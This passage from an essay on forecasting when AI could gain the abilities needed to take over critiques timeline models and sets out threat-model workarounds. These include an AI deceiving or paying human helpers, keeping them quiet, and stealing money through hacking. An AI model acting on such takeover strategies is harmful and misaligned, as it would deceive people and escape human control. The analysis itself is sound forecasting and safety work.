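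The last row of the table is the most relevant to unmeasured abilities. It makes up about 13% of Lifland's total, 9% of Jurkovic's and 20% of FutureSearch's.

The medians understate how much delay the forecasters allowed for. Lifland's 80% interval for unknown gaps runs from 1 to 30 months. The model's distribution is skewed, and a small chance of a very long delay raises the mean to about 13 months, more than double the median of 5.5.

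There is little evidence for any of these allowances. FutureSearch published the same reasoning for its 14.7 months as for its feedback estimate, so it gives no separate reason to expect a delay. Schwarz later said the most likely unforeseen difficulty was communication between agents, since a team of them has to decide who does what and how to combine the results. The Hugging Face attack suggests that agents can already do some of this, although breaking into a company is different from maintaining its software for years.

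Forecasters could test such allowances using old lists of what AI still lacked for tasks it has since mastered. They could count how many of the obstacles that caused delays were on each list. If half were missing, an allowance of 10% or 20% would look far too small.

Critics of the method expect people to discover more required abilities once AI has closed the gaps on a list, because people are bad at working out which abilities a task requires. For example, some people once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. Lifland accepts the warning, but replies that with most earlier benchmarks, people could tell that solving them would still leave AI far from doing an engineer's job. RE-Bench is much closer to the work itself, so surprises should be less likely. This is a good argument about coding, but it would be weaker for a takeover, since nobody has a benchmark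 that closely resembles one.

#### Problems in the model

A physicist who reviewed the code objected that the forecast looked more empirical than it was. The curve that the forecasters fitted to past RE-Bench scores predicted saturation in 2026, but their simulation instead used ranges they had chosen themselves. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, while Jurkovic's ended in November 2026.

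The physicist also criticised the assumption that progress might accelerate in a particular way. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then all later ones together with it, however many there are, take

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T ÷ 0.1 = 10T.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as they estimate, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting value, even one nanosecond.

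The forecasters corrected several mistakes and paid the physicist $500 for finding them. They agreed that RE-Bench might not belong in the model. But they defended using judgement where data were missing and called their forecast the least bad one available. They also argued that some acceleration is likely, since going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks.

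Publishing a rough model is reasonable if nobody has a better one, but people who used this one could get very different answers from the same list of gaps. FutureSearch's total, for example, is more than twice Jurkovic's. The model is therefore better for finding out what a forecast depends on than for choosing a year.

#### What the forecasters use in 2026

Lifland and his colleagues have since moved to a model that relies mainly on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and gives less weight to the companies' revenue and METR's time horizons. In the simplest version, the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. One member of the group estimates that AI currently makes these programmers twice as fast, that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months, and that fully automated coding corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The speed-up minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which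 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

This handles unknown gaps more neatly than the old list did. If AI is bad at some part of programming, it saves programmers less time, whether or not anybody has identified the problem. But nobody knows the present speed-up very well. The same forecaster regards 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, and starting from there would take 44 months. Much of the evidence for fast growth comes from surveys of Anthropic's employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them.

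Forecasters can't apply the method to most other takeover-relevant abilities, because it relies on people who already use AI for the work and can say how much time it saves. Even for coding, Lifland sets his forecast later than the model's output to allow for mistakes he doesn't know about, though by less than he did in 2025.

### Abilities that AI doesn't have yet

Forecasters who work from long lists of remaining gaps tend to predict slower progress. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that people who start from present abilities expect too little change. He shows a 2016 table of what AI could do at the time, which doesn't mention programming, mathematics, answering questions or generating images. Anyone who had assumed that future AI would just do the things in the table better would have missed most of what mattered by 2025.

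Erdil's more recent example is an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by only 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu counted the tasks that existing language models could affect and estimated how much money the models would save. Erdil considers this a reasonable estimate for slightly better language models, but he expects AI to learn many tasks that it can't do at all today.

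For such tasks there is no trend to extend, so Erdil starts from the human brain, which shows that each is possible with a certain amount of computation. He thinks developers already have enough computing power and data for most tasks and lack only a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one, using at most about 10⁴⁵ operations, a limit set by the laws of physics. Developers may have used up to 10³⁰ so far. If the amount they need is equally likely to fall in any of the 15 factors of ten between these numbers, and if they increase their total a thousandfold by 2030, their chance of finding the algorithm by then is 3/15, or 20%. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, but thinks the true figure is higher, since extra computation could make up for a worse algorithm.

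The 20% comes largely from treating every factor of ten as equally likely, an assumption that no data support. Erdil's historical examples are also selected. He lists abilities that surprised people, but a fair test would also include abilities that people expected by 2025 and that didn't arrive. Still, he is right in his main point that a score near zero is very weak evidence that an ability is decades away, as the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores showed.

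Erdil's approach also suggests that, among the six abilities, AI will match humans early at AI research and late at physical production. Evolution had far longer to improve our movement and perception than our scientific reasoning, so human performance should be easier to match in science. Erdil accepts ordinary extrapolation for tasks that AI already does with some competence, so a forecaster can extrapolate AISI's hacking trend and keep a much wider range for physical production.

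### Why the last gap matters most

Suppose that a takeover would need five abilities, and that each has an 80% chance of arriving by a certain date. If they arrive independently, the chance of having all five is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 33%.

If one general ability drives all the others, so that they arrive together or not at all, the chance of the whole set arriving is 80%. Two forecasters can therefore agree on the chance of each ability and still differ by 47 percentage points on the chance of the whole set.

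The truth is probably in between. When Lifland and Jurkovic simulated the sizes of their gaps, they assumed a correlation of 0.7, reasoning that whatever makes one gap hard to close is likely to affect the others. The same assumption here gives about a 59% chance of having all five. The common factor in benchmark scores somewhat supports a high correlation. But almost all of those benchmarks test tasks done at a computer, so they don't show whether physical production would keep pace.

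The chance of having all the abilities can't be higher than the chance of having the least likely one, however strongly they are linked. If four of the five are 99% certain and physical production has a 20% chance, the chance of having all five is at most 20%. Another record in mathematics or hacking would hardly change that. A forecaster should probably spend most of their time on the ability that is slowest to develop, which usually has the worst data.

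The same reasoning applies to dates. Imagine five unrelated gaps that each last five years on average and are equally likely to close in any month. The first one closes after one year on average (5 ÷ 5). The last closes after

5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) = 11.4 years.

Someone who checked after two years would typically find one or two closed gaps, and these would be a bad guide to when the fifth will close.

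The calculation applies only to plans that fail if any one of the abilities is missing. A system that was excellent at hacking and hopeless at everything else could still do enormous damage.

### Working round a missing ability

Few real plans are that rigid. A company without a lawyer hires one, and an AI system that can't do something might find another way. If it could find a substitute for a missing ability three times out of four, an ability with an 80% chance of being present would have a 95% chance of being either present or replaced (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75). The chance of having all five covered would then be 77%, even if they were independent.

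Human helpers are the most obvious substitute. Toner expects combinations of people and AI to remain important for quite a long time, because people can compensate for AI's weaknesses. She is talking about ordinary work, but an AI system that could pay, persuade or deceive people might use them in the same way. She also thinks people in powerful positions may increasingly take advice from AI. A system whose advice they usually followed could greatly influence an organisation without being able to run it.

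However, an AI system that relied on people for physical work would need to be good at guiding them, which may be another open gap. Toner's husband is a chemist who builds parts for his experiments, finds that they don't quite work and builds others. In theory, an experienced colleague could advise him by video, but Toner finds it hard to imagine an AI system doing this well without decades of hands-on experience. The randomised laboratory trial, in which AI gave beginners no measurable advantage, supports her doubt, though only for models from mid-2025.

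The system would also need to keep its human helpers willing and quiet, so using them in place of physical skill makes the plan depend more on persuasion. If the system turned out to be bad at persuasion, that weakness would block two parts of the plan, because it would lose both the helpers and the public support it needed.

Sometimes a system can change the task instead. Toner notes that some research on materials already suits robots, because a machine can mix the ingredients and measure the result. A system that couldn't tinker could stick to that kind of research. One that was bad at earning money might steal it if it was good enough at hacking.

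People may be poor judges of which workarounds are easy for AI. The idea of a jagged frontier comes from a study co-written by the business scholar Ethan Mollick. In his diagram, which Toner adapts, tasks that seem equally hard to humans lie on both sides of the limit of what AI can do. In the AI Village shop, for example, clicking a button is much easier for a person than writing a program that publishes the page without a click, but the program may well be easier for a language model. A forecaster who records "can't use the button" as a lasting obstacle has only described how a human would do the job. It is safer to ask what the plan has to achieve and then look for every way to achieve it.

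A takeover would also have opponents, unlike most benchmark tasks. Toner points out that AI is much harder to rely on where someone is trying to make it fail, as in military work, because people can still trick models into misbehaving. Opponents could also block workarounds, for example by watching for stolen money or checking who is really giving an order.

Both the order in which abilities arrive and the date of the last one matter. Toner argues that if progress stays uneven, people who want AI to help defend against hackers or diseases should work hard on those uses now instead of waiting for general progress. If they succeed, stronger defences will mean that AI systems need to be better at hacking before a takeover becomes possible.
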